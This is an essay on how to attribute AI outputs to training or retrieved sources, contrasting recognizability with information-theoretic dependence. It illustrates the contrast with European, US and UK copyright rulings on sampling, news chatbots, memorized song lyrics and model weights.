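# Recognizability in human terms versus information-theoretic dependence as standards for AI accountability

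## Two standards for saying what influenced an output

Many people contribute to an AI system's output: authors and artists made the works it was trained on, a developer chose the training method, another company may have built it into a product, and a user typed the request. When the output copies a song, slanders someone or turns down a customer on bad grounds, the people affected want to know which contributions shaped it and who should answer for it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) sorts the contributions into five layers: the choice of what the system optimizes, its training, its deployment, the user's prompt, and a duty of care that continues after release. Hilbert argues that courts can then apply the familiar inquiries of attribution, causation and apportionment of liability. All three require a way to tell whether a particular source influenced a particular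 output.

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability, in the narrow sense, as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For an AI output, this requires a source (a book, a stage of training, somebody's instruction), a link from that source to the output, and a forum that can follow the link when somebody presents it. One of these can be present without the others. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that provenance records can establish that AI took part in a piece of work without settling who must explain an error in it.

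An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as too weak. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer was entitled to an explanation that made it possible to understand and challenge the decision, and that handing over the algorithm would not provide one, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The court suggested that one suitable way to explain the decision was to state how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

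### The standards and their errors

Under the **recognizability standard**, an influence counts only if a person, or a program standing in for one, can identify it in the output. For example, a juror might listen to two songs, or a program might search for matching strings of words. Under the **dependence standard**, an influence counts if the output, or its probability, measurably varies with the source, even if no one can recognize the source in the output. Investigators test for this by altering the source or comparing many outputs.

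Researchers on language models already work with both ideas under other names. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge and colleagues, 2023) traces "corroborative" attribution to natural language processing and "contributive" attribution to research on explaining models. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) use "corroborative" for similarity between an output and an existing text, and "contributive" for a text's causal effect on the model. They write that similarity may be easier for people to grasp, but it does not show that the model relied on the text. Causal methods, however, can identify a text that seems unrelated to the output.

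Either standard can lead to two kinds of error. A **missed influence** is a failure to identify a source that shaped the output. A **false attribution** is the naming of a source that did not shape the output, or not in a way that matters. An observer who looks for likeness will overlook influences that leave no visible mark, and will also name sources that only resemble the output. Every document in a large training set changes the model slightly, so an investigator who measures dependence will count almost any document as an influence unless someone sets a threshold.

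Measurement can also miss a real influence. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) covers distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, and attempts to identify the source model from the trained model's answers. Further training could make an earlier source undetectable by the methods tested, so a failure to detect a source does not establish that it was not used.

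### How a source gets into an output

A generative model starts as a network with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters or weights. In the case of a language model, the developer cuts a body of text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and has the network assign a probability to every token that might come next. Training software compares this forecast with the token that really follows, works out how a small change in each parameter would have improved the forecast, and shifts all the parameters slightly in that direction. In its simplest form the update is

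θ_new = θ_old − ηG

where θ stands for the parameters, G for the gradient of the forecasting error over a small batch of examples, and η for the size of the step. The software repeats this across the whole corpus. Developers usually add later stages, such as fine-tuning on narrower material and training on human judgements of the model's answers.

A document thus changes the model through small shifts, which later documents overlay with their own. The procedure does not record which document caused which shift. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) contrast this with a search engine, noting that generative models do not track the provenance of their outputs.

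Training produces a probability distribution, which Vyas and colleagues write as p(y|x), the probability of output y given prompt x. To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and draws the next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Since the same prompt can give different texts on different runs, a source may influence an output by making it more or less likely, without determining it. Image generators have different internal workings but also draw an output from a distribution that depends on the prompt. A source can also enter through the prompt instead of through training, for example as a document that the system retrieves before it answers.

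### Dependence measured in bits

The usual measure of statistical dependence is **mutual information**: the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a source S and an output Y,

I(S;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|S)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output, in bits, and H(Y|S) is the uncertainty that remains once the source is known. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two are independent.

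Suppose a program writes business letters, and at one point in each letter either "begin" or "start" would do. Before each letter, someone secretly tosses a fair coin, and the program writes "begin" on heads and "start" on tails. An observer who doesn't know the result of the toss has 1 bit of uncertainty about which word will appear. Learning the result removes that uncertainty, so the word carries 1 bit of information about the coin.

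Now let the word agree with the coin only 90% of the time. Roweis (2005), in *Channel Capacity*, derives the general result for a fair coin and an error rate f:

I = 1 − H₂(f), with H₂(f) = f log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) log₂(1/(1 − f))

For f = 0.1, the second term is 0.47, which leaves about 0.53 bits. MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, gives the same figure for a communication channel that flips a tenth of the bits it transmits.

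No reader of the letters notices anything in either case. Reading more of them does not help: over a thousand letters each word turns up about half the time, just as it would with no coin. The pattern exists only between the letters and the record of tosses, and a few dozen letters set beside that record would expose it. (How much an observer with limited methods can extract, the "usable information", is a separate quantity.)

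Mutual information is an average over everything the system might produce, whereas a complaint normally concerns one output. The quantity for a single case is the **pointwise** ratio

log₂ [ p(output | source) / p(output) ]

and mutual information is its average. With the 90% coin, a word that agrees with the toss scores log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. A word that disagrees scores log₂(0.1/0.5), about −2.32 bits; the negative sign means that this toss made this word less likely. Weighting the two by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.53 again.

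A source's average influence can be far smaller than its influence in a single case. Suppose that, on some prompt, a model produces a certain sentence once in a thousand runs if a particular book was in its training data, and once in a trillion runs if it was not. An auditor starts with even odds on whether the book was there. Observing whether the sentence appears in a run gives, on average, about 0.0005 bits of information about the book, and anyone who looked only at this average would call the influence negligible. But when the sentence does appear, its probability given the book is twice its overall probability, so the pointwise ratio is 1 bit. This is the maximum for a source with even prior odds, and the auditor can be almost certain that the book was in the training data.

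### Correlation and counterfactuals

Neither measure shows why the dependence exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the standard example of a barometer that falls before a storm. The barometer has no effect on the weather, but its fall and the storm are correlated because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both.

In a second example from the same source, the leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre troupe often eat at the same restaurant, where the food is tainted one night in ten. Each falls ill with probability 0.8 if the food is tainted and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but the actual figure is 7.3%. One actor's illness therefore provides about 1.3 bits of pointwise information about the other's, although neither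 infects the other. The correlation is also not enough to establish the cause on a given night. When both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is about 88%, so there is roughly a one in eight chance that the food was fine and both fell ill by coincidence.

The same structure can arise in training data. Suppose two newspapers print stories based on the same agency report, and a model trains on only one of the papers. The model's outputs will correlate with the other paper's text, even though that paper did not influence them.

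**Counterfactual influence** is the change in an output when one source is removed or altered and everything else is held fixed. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the accountability of a training stage in this way. They ask how the finished model would behave if the updates from that stage had not occurred, and take the difference

τ = Y(1) − Y(0)

between the behaviour with the stage and the behaviour without it. Only one of these histories ever took place, so an investigator must either retrain the model or, as Zhang and colleagues do, estimate the missing one.

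If the behaviour is the log probability of an output, τ is again the logarithm of a ratio, but the denominator is now the probability of the output under a model that lacked the source. In the pointwise ratio, the denominator was an average over the cases with and without the source. Vyas and colleagues make this comparison for individual copyrighted works. For the book and the sentence above, τ is the logarithm of a billion, about 30 bits, and no longer depends on the auditor's starting odds.

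Counterfactual influence can also exist where mutual information is zero. Suppose the letter-writing program flips two secret coins and writes "begin" when they match and "start" when they differ. An observer who knows only one coin learns nothing about the word, yet turning over either coin always changes it. The observer can detect this dependence only by holding the other coin fixed. Removal tests can miss influence too. If a corpus contains two copies of a passage, deleting either one may change nothing, so each copy seems to have had no influence even though the model learned the passage from the pair.

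The counterfactual version is the better guide for assigning blame, because a correlation doesn't show causation: a falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause it. Counterfactual evidence is also much harder to obtain, and investigators often have only correlations.

### Likeness without dependence

The hidden coin shows dependence that no one can recognize. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991) contains an example of the reverse, a recognizable match without dependence. The court imagined two poets who know nothing of each other and write the same poem. Neither poem is novel, the court said, but both are original, so each poet can hold a copyright. A reader would see that the poems match, but the second poet would have written the same lines even if the first had never lived.

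Two poets who don't know each other's work can't have copied from each other, but their poems may still have a common cause, such as an older poem that both had read. Without any shared source, the pointwise ratio is 1, and its logarithm is zero bits. A match without a shared source is very unlikely for all but short texts. With ten plausible choices for each of a hundred words, the chance of producing one particular poem is one in 10¹⁰⁰. That is why similarity is good evidence of copying in ordinary life, and why courts also ask whether the accused could have seen the earlier work. The evidence is weaker for short or formulaic texts.

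| | The output depends on the source | The output does not depend on the source |
|---|---|---|
| **A reader recognizes the source** | A directory that reprints a rival's invented entries. Both standards count the influence. | Two poets with the same poem. The recognizability standard gives a false attribution. |
| **A reader does not recognize the source** | A synonym that follows a hidden coin. The recognizability standard misses the influence. | A text and an unrelated book. Both standards clear the book. |

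The directory in the table comes from the *Feist* case. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published its subscribers' names, towns and numbers. Feist, which compiled a directory for a wider area, used Rural's listings without consent, and 1,309 of its 46,878 entries were identical to Rural's. A match on a genuine entry is weak evidence of copying, because the subscriber's real name and number could have reached any directory by another route. But four of the matching entries were fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copyists, so no real subscriber could have been the common cause of their appearing in both directories.

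Copying was therefore certain, and anyone who compared the two books could see it. Rural still could not claim the names and numbers, since copyright does not protect facts. Under both standards, the entries came from Rural's book, but this did not settle whether Feist had taken anything that belonged to Rural.

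## Recognizable copying in court: a drum sample, a table and a news chatbot

Feist was free to reprint Rural's listings because nobody owns facts. When a work contains protected material, courts usually find infringement only if the defendant took something from the work, which is a question of dependence, and a person can recognize what the defendant took. Several recent AI cases also concern harms that can arise even when nobody recognizes anything in the output.

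### Two seconds of Kraftwerk

The German band Kraftwerk released the track "Metall auf Metall" in 1977. Twenty years later, the composers Moses Pelham and Martin Haas had a song out, "Nur mir", for which they had electronically copied about two seconds of Kraftwerk's rhythm and looped it continuously. Kraftwerk's founders sued, relying among other claims on the right of a phonogram producer, which lets whoever makes a sound recording control copies of it.

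The later record contained a sound taken from the earlier one, so dependence was certain. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in 2019 that this was not enough to establish infringement. According to the CJEU's *Sampling without authorisation can infringe a phonogram producer's rights* (2019), a producer can object to unauthorized sampling unless the sampler has modified the sound until it is "unrecognisable to the ear". In the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the reasoning, someone who alters a sample that far in exercising artistic freedom has not made a "reproduction".

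A sound engineer with both recordings might still be able to prove where a disguised sample came from. Under the ruling, that proof would make no difference. The court knowingly let a real influence go, and it did so to protect the arts, not because such influences are hard to detect. Dependence still matters, however. A band that plays the same rhythm and records it afresh does not infringe the producer's right, however alike the two recordings sound, because it has copied no recording. (The composer may have a separate claim.)

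The dispute continued because listeners could recognize the loop in "Nur mir". In June 2021 Germany introduced a copyright exception for pastiche, and the German Federal Court of Justice asked the CJEU what "pastiche" covers. The CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026) gives its answer of 14 April 2026. A pastiche evokes an existing work, differs noticeably from it, and uses some of its protected elements in an artistic or creative dialogue "that is recognisable as such". Tributes, jokes and open imitations of style can qualify, but concealed imitation and plagiarism cannot. The artist's intentions do not matter if a person who knows the earlier work would recognize the pastiche. The CJEU left the decision on "Nur mir" to the German court, which had already noted findings that the song engages artistically with the Kraftwerk rhythm and recognizably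 alludes to it, despite a slower tempo and a changed metre.

A recognizable sample can thus hurt or help the musician who uses it. A musician who disguises a sample completely needs no exception, and one who openly plays with a famous recording may qualify for one. Musicians are at risk when listeners can recognize the sample but hear no dialogue with its source.

Whether a sample is recognizable depends largely on who is listening, since a Kraftwerk fan will notice things that a casual listener won't. In IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026), the legal scholar Eleonora Rosati calls the 2019 recognizability standard "puzzling". She suggests the 2026 judgment may help explain it, because the court described an observer who is familiar with the earlier work and has "the requisite intellectual understanding". This observer is a legal fiction, like the average consumer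 in trade mark law, and courts have yet to decide how much the observer knows.

### What two tables have in common

The *Pelham* ruling of 2019 concerned a right in recordings. On 4 December 2025 the CJEU set out a similar test for copyright itself, in two joined cases about furniture. The Swedish design firm Asplund had accused the retailer Mio of copying its dining tables, and the Swiss manufacturer USM was in dispute with konektra over a modular furniture system. A court deciding on infringement must determine whether the later product reproduces creative elements of the protected work "in a recognisable manner", according to IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025). It does not matter whether the two products make the same overall visual impression.

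This idea of recognition is narrower than general likeness. Two tables may look nearly identical to a shopper because both makers needed a flat top at dining height and drew on the same familiar shapes. The CJEU told courts to look for the maker's free and creative choices and to disregard features dictated by technical or other constraints. Only a recognizable reproduction of the creative choices counts. The rule excludes a large class of false attributions, those where a common function or tradition explains the resemblance. It also covers a product that looks different as a whole but recognizably reuses one creative element.

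IPPT reports that a claim does not fail merely because somebody else could have arrived at a similar design. Actual independent creation remains a defence, because a designer who never drew on the earlier table, like the second poet in *Feist*, has not reproduced it. Ordinary copyright infringement therefore requires both dependence and recognition, and even certain dependence or perfect recognition is not enough on its own.

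### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

The first generative AI case to reach the CJEU arose from an article on one of the free, advertising-funded websites run by Like Company, a Hungarian publisher. The article, published in July 2023, reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarize it in Hungarian. Gemini's answer included two things that were not in the article. As *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports, it described a special pool, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water (those dimensions give 1,875), and it said that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment.

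Like Company relied on the press publishers' right, an EU right over the online use of news publications, rather than on copyright in its articles. The Hungarian court that referred the case said the dispute was about a chatbot displaying text "partially identical" to a publisher's web page, according to the CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025).

The article could have reached Gemini's answer through the training data, or Gemini might have fetched it from the web after the user asked, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General (an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide), gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November 2026. He found nothing to support the claim that Google had trained its models on these articles and called the questions about training hypothetical,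 but he presumed that the chatbot had used the articles to answer users (Szpunar, 2026).

At the hearing, a judge had asked whether Google accepted that there was a risk of memorization, in which a model retains training text and can then reproduce it. Google's lawyer conceded that no statistical system can rule it out completely, but said there was no evidence of it in this case, as Eunseo Hong reported for Courthouse News. Courts in Munich and London have had to answer a separate question, whether a trained model is itself a copy.

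The CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) sets out Szpunar's two-part test for retrieval. The first part is whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, in particular by getting round a paywall or another effective technical barrier. The second is whether its answer reproduces the article. The answer may repeat the article's facts, but it reproduces the article if it reuses the form of expression recognizably, and to such an extent that the user no longer needs to read the original. Rijo explains that either unlawful access or an answer of this kind can be enough for infringement.

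The access part tests only dependence. It concerns how the text got into the system, so a publisher could in principle succeed even if no reader could find a trace of the article in the answer. The part about the answer combines recognition with substitution. A paraphrase that follows the article's way of telling the story may infringe, while a plain list of the same facts does not. On this test, the dolphin summary does not appear to infringe, because Like Company had no paywall and much of what Gemini wrote was not in the article.

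The distinction may do little to help a publisher that depends on page views. Many readers want only the facts, and a chatbot that extracts them accurately and puts them in its own words can make the article unnecessary without reusing its expression. Such an answer would depend almost entirely on the article, because removing the article from the retrieved material would remove the facts from the answer. Szpunar would still allow it, because the right exists to protect investment in a publication and does not give publishers a monopoly on the news.

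The competition scholar Schrepel (2026) criticizes the opinion's economics in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counting 34 premises about the market, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers can bargain with a company like Google, and Schrepel writes that no competition authority has found this to be so. If Schrepel is right, the access part of the test offers weak protection, since a publisher that needs Google's traffic may not be in a position to refuse Google access.

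Szpunar would hold a chatbot's provider responsible if infringing uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. His opinion does not bind the CJEU, which has not yet ruled.

### Copying in fact and wrongful taking

American courts consider dependence and recognition at separate stages. In the classic case, *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), the songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of taking several hits, including "Night and Day", from Arnstein's songs. The federal appeals court in New York distinguished copying in fact from wrongful taking, which it called improper appropriation.

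Copying in fact is the historical question of whether Porter drew on Arnstein's songs at all. Defendants rarely admit this, so a plaintiff usually proves it by showing that the defendant had access to the earlier work, meaning an opportunity to hear it, and that the two works are similar. Experts may analyze the music to find similarities. Access cannot prove copying if the works have no similarities, but similarities can prove it without evidence of access if they are striking enough to rule out independent creation.

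Wrongful taking concerns how much of the protected work the defendant used. Courts judge this by how ordinary listeners respond, rather than by expert analysis. Later courts usually speak of substantial similarity. A composer might admit to studying a rival's song for weeks and still win, if lay listeners hear nothing of substance from it in the new song.

In this scheme, likeness is both evidence of a causal link, which expert analysis can strengthen, and part of the wrong itself, which only the lay audience can judge. Access matters only for the causal link, and it now rules out few claims because almost anyone can find almost any published song online. The federal appeals court for the western states cited this problem in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020) when it abandoned a rule that let plaintiffs show less similarity if they had strong proof of access. When a developer has trained a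 model on a large part of the web, access will often be easy to establish, and the parties will argue about the output instead.

A person can copy without knowing it. In *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976), the owner of "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons, sued over George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord". "He's So Fine" uses one short musical phrase four times, then a second phrase four times. Harrison's song follows the same pattern, except that a passage of similar length replaces the last use of the second phrase. Neither phrase was unusual, but the judge found the sequence highly distinctive. He did not think Harrison had used the song deliberately. He concluded that Harrison's subconscious had supplied a combination it already knew to be successful, and held that this was still infringement.

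The judge had no record of what went on in Harrison's mind, and Harrison's own account could not settle the matter. The judge inferred the influence from Harrison's access to the earlier song and from a pattern that was unlikely to arise twice by chance. A court could draw the same inference about a generative model, which also keeps no record of where its phrases came from. But the inference works only when the influence leaves a conspicuous pattern. If Harrison had absorbed something more diffuse from the Chiffons, such as a taste for a certain kind of chorus, the court could not have detected it, and would have had no ground for liability if it had.

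### Harm without resemblance

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about a harm that can occur even if no output resembles any particular book. Both cases depended on fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors objected to the use of their books to train the Claude models but did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use. The authors also complained that Claude would produce a flood of competing books, and Alsup replied that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write. He did not excuse the pirated copies Anthropic had collected for a permanent library, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion. As with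 Szpunar's access test, that liability did not depend on what appeared in an output.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because teaching a child to write does not enable one person to generate countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. A model trained on books may fill the market with similar books, so that human authors sell fewer, even if no generated book copies a protected sentence. Chhabria called this harm market dilution and expected it to affect authors of ordinary romances or spy novels more than famous writers. Meta still won because the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. Testing had also failed to make Meta's model reproduce more than 50 words of any of their books.

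Market dilution is a claim about dependence, and it is difficult to prove. The natural way to measure it is to compare an author's actual sales with what they would have been if the developer had not trained on these books. Leaving out a single book would probably change sales very little, since the model would still write passable romances, but leaving out all romances might change them a lot. This is the problem of the duplicated passage on a larger scale, and it is unclear how a court should divide such a harm among individual plaintiffs.

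*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* involved more direct competition. Thomson Reuters owns the legal research service Westlaw, whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Ross Intelligence was building a rival search engine. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the contractors graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractors drew thousands of the questions from Westlaw headnotes.

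Both a headnote and a memo question might resemble each other simply because each echoes the judge's words. The trial court dealt with this possible common cause by comparing all three texts. An expert for Ross had identified 2,830 headnotes whose memo questions closely resembled them. For 2,243 of these, the court found that the question was so close to the headnote, and so far from the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. In the notation for pointwise dependence, the court was in effect looking for a high value of

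log₂ [ p(question | headnote, opinion) / p(question | opinion) ]

This quantity is large only where the headnote accounts for wording that the opinion does not. Judge Stephanos Bibas needed no expert for the separate question of substantial similarity. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he considered himself an ordinary user of headnotes and made the comparison himself.

Anyone who read the memos could recognize the headnotes in them, but Ross's customers never saw the memos. The search engine generated no text and returned only passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns. Ross built its appeal on this point. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists Ross's question as whether fair use covers training data for a tool that "produced only non-infringing outputs".

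On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the ruling as the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose while hoping to compete directly. Ross had advertised its service against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to it.

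The decision shifts a court's search for recognizable copying from the output to an intermediate step in training. Its reach is disputed. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, treats it as a warning to chatbot makers in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. However, Ross was not generative, and it offered much the same service as the company whose text it had used. A general-purpose model competes far less directly with any given book.

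Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that expression loses protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection has some force for headnotes, since Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's language and to keep to 800 characters where possible. It is weaker for the 2,243 headnotes at issue, because the trial court selected cases where the memo question departed from the opinion's wording and stayed close to the headnote's.

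### Who may use a style

Market dilution worries authors partly because the rest of copyright gives them no control over their style. The usual argument for leaving style free is that later artists need it. Nicholas Emiliou, the Advocate General in the second *Pelham* case, observed that artists in every field have borrowed from earlier work "since the dawn of time" (quoted by IPKat). *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), a Google-funded paper by legal scholars, argues similarly that paraphrased news summaries should remain free.

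A right in style would also produce many false attributions, because few styles have a single source. When a viewer recognizes a manner of painting in a generated image, that manner may have come from the artist who made it famous, from that artist's teachers, or from hundreds of imitators, and the viewer cannot tell which. Replacing recognition with dependence would not solve the problem, because without a threshold every novelist would owe something to every book he or she had read.

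Critics reply that the line between style and expression is not so clear. Emiliou himself warned that someone who closely imitates the style of a single work may take elements that are original, especially in combination. A prompt for an image in the style of one particular painting might therefore lead to infringement where a prompt for an Impressionist landscape would not. The CJEU did not address his point about style, and said only that the pastiche exception concerns protected elements.

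The other reply concerns scale. A human imitator needs years to learn a style and days or months to produce each work, so the original artist keeps much of the market. A model removes both limits. Under Judge Chhabria's reasoning, courts could respond to this without giving anyone ownership of a style, because what must be excused is the copying of whole books for training, and the competing outputs matter only as a consequence of that copying. Judge Alsup would answer that copyright has never protected authors from competitors who copy none of their expression. The judges disagree about which losses count as harm under copyright law, so better measurement of influence would not resolve the dispute. It would matter more under proposals that redefine infringement, either by limiting how much a work may raise the probability of an output or by comparing an image generator with one trained without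 a given artist's work.

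## Song lyrics inside model weights: rulings in Munich and London

A file of model weights is a very long list of numbers that looks nothing like a song or a photograph. Courts in Munich and London have had to decide whether such a file can still be a copy of a work in the training data. If it can, a developer may infringe copyright by storing or distributing the model, even if no user ever asks for the work. Filters that block infringing answers would not remove the copy.

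No one can recognize a song in a model's weights, so under the recognizability standard a claimant has to get the model to produce it first. But if dependence alone were enough, a model would be a copy of almost everything it was trained on.

### Nine lyrics, with online search switched off

GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) ruled on 11 November 2025. The songs include Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Rolf Zuckowski's children's song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). All nine lyrics were in OpenAI's training data.

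GEMA's lawyers used GPT-4 and custom assistants built on GPT-4o to ask ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song, then for its chorus and first two verses. ChatGPT replied with altered versions of the lyrics. It did not search the web, so the words could not have come from a page it had just fetched. The custom assistants' instructions described an expert who could reproduce song lyrics correctly and in full, but did not include the lyrics.

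The Munich court held that it could establish memorization by comparing the original lyrics with ChatGPT's answers to simple prompts. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court said memorization goes beyond extracting information from the training data, because the parameters "completely adopt" that data. The court did not decide how this happens inside the model.

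Under German law, any physical fixation of a work is a reproduction if it can make the work perceptible to human senses, directly or with technical help. It was therefore enough that the lyrics were somewhere in the parameters and that a user could retrieve them. GEMA did not have to identify a separate block of data for each song.

The court found infringement both in the model and in its answers. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts for information such as patterns. The court applied it to copies made while preparing a training corpus, but not to lyrics that remained in the model. The court held OpenAI responsible for the answers because GEMA's prompts were too simple to have provoked them, but rejected GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them. An appeal is pending.

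Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the evidence showed only what ChatGPT could be prompted to write, and that the court had to assume what this revealed about the parameters. But information about the lyrics must have been in the weights, because the words were not in the prompt, the chatbot did not look them up, and several verses could hardly match by luck. It is less obvious that information in this form amounts to a copy.

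### Six melodies that the prompt did not contain

On 31 July 2026 the same court decided GEMA's case against Suno, a US company whose program generates songs on request. GEMA sued over the music of "Big in Japan", "Rasputin", "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and of the refrain from "Mambo No. 5". It did not sue over the lyrics, because its staff and lawyers had typed those in, along with the title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". The prompts specified no melody, harmony or rhythm.

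Suno said that GEMA had provoked the results with thousands of elaborate prompts. LG München I (2026) found that only 338 of GEMA's 3,779 prompts concerned these six songs: 176 were for "Atemlos", 124 for "Big in Japan", and between 4 and 14 for each of the other four. In the court's view, entering the same prompt again does not steer the program, because the input, the weights and therefore the probabilities are unchanged. Lyrics influence which syllables fall on a stressed beat, but the same words can be set to a slow ballad or a fast dance track. Since neither the prompt nor chance could explain the melodies, the court concluded that they came from the model.

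Suno's program makes two recordings for each prompt, so GEMA had up to 352 versions of "Atemlos" and could choose the most striking. This raises the chance of a coincidental match at most 352-fold. If a single recording had a one in a billion chance of matching a long melody by luck, the chance over all 352 would still be only about one in 2.8 million. The repeated attempts therefore do little to weaken the case that the model had retained the song. They are much better evidence of how readily it produces the song. According to Conventus Law, the court considered this when it rejected the argument that Suno made the works available to users at a time of their choosing, since a match might take up to 176 identical prompts.

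Suno also argued that its parameters had too little capacity to hold even 1% of the training data. The court considered this irrelevant because GEMA was complaining about only six songs. A model can retain little of its training data on average and still retain a few items almost completely, just as a source with little average influence can dominate a single output. Popular songs might be exceptions because, as Suno itself had explained, the training data can contain many versions of one song, which strengthen the model's association between a title or lyric and particular musical features.

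The court compared the model to MP3 and progressive JPEG files. An MP3 discards the parts of a sound that people cannot hear, yet copyright law treats it as a copy of the music. A progressive JPEG scatters the information about an image throughout the file. The court held that a model similarly reproduces a song if its statistical information enables it to generate a recognizable version, even though the details are lost and no single parameter stores the tune. This requirement was looser than the one in the OpenAI case, where the court had referred to complete adoption.

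The analogy is weak in one respect, because any standard player turns an MP3 file into the same sound every time, whereas Suno's program needed the lyrics and sometimes many attempts. The court answered that the neural network gives the same result for the same input, and that chance enters only later, when the software selects from the probabilities. It added that an ordinary user had been able to extract the songs, but that a copy would exist even if this required expert knowledge and full access to the parameters. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a commentary on the OpenAI case, argues instead that a copy exists only if people can perceive it through normal use of the medium.

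The judges kept recognition as a test of the model's outputs, but did not require that ordinary people be able to elicit those outputs. They judged the outputs as an average listener would, compared the melodies note by note and refused to appoint an expert.

Suno infringed in four ways, according to Conventus Law:

- It copied the recordings in the United States to train its models. The court applied US law and rejected fair use, but left open whether the weights were also copies under that law.
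- It reproduced the six works in the model stored on servers in Germany.
- It communicated the works to the public by offering a model that held them ready for retrieval.
- It reproduced the works in the outputs and communicated those to the public.

Suno could appeal against the judgment.

### Getty's photographs and Stable Diffusion

The High Court in London had reached a different result on 4 November 2025, a week before the OpenAI ruling. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI, whose image generator Stable Diffusion had Getty photographs in its training data. During the trial Getty dropped its copyright claim about the outputs and its claim about the training, for which it had no evidence of copying in the UK, leaving a claim about the model itself. UK law prohibits importing or distributing an article that is an "infringing copy", and an imported article can qualify if making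 it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article could be intangible, so a file of weights could in principle qualify. Getty argued that the file did not need to contain any photograph, because making it had involved copying photographs. The judge disagreed, reasoning that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that exposure to the photographs had altered the weights without leaving the photographs in them. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* reports her finding that Stable Diffusion did not "store or reproduce" Getty's images.

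Getty's argument relied on dependence alone. The weights would have been different if Stability had not copied the photographs, and Getty said that this was enough to make them an infringing copy. By rejecting that argument, the judge avoided a very broad rule, under which a critic's notes might become an infringing copy if the critic had worked from a pirated book.

The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. GEMA had shown that the models reproduced the lyrics of particular songs. Getty's surviving claim did not depend on whether Stable Diffusion could reproduce particular photographs, and the judge did not have to decide what would follow if it could. Under her test, a model that does store a work could apparently still count as a copy. Image generators can memorize. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments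 in which carefully designed prompts produced close matches to specific photographs. The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in November 2026.

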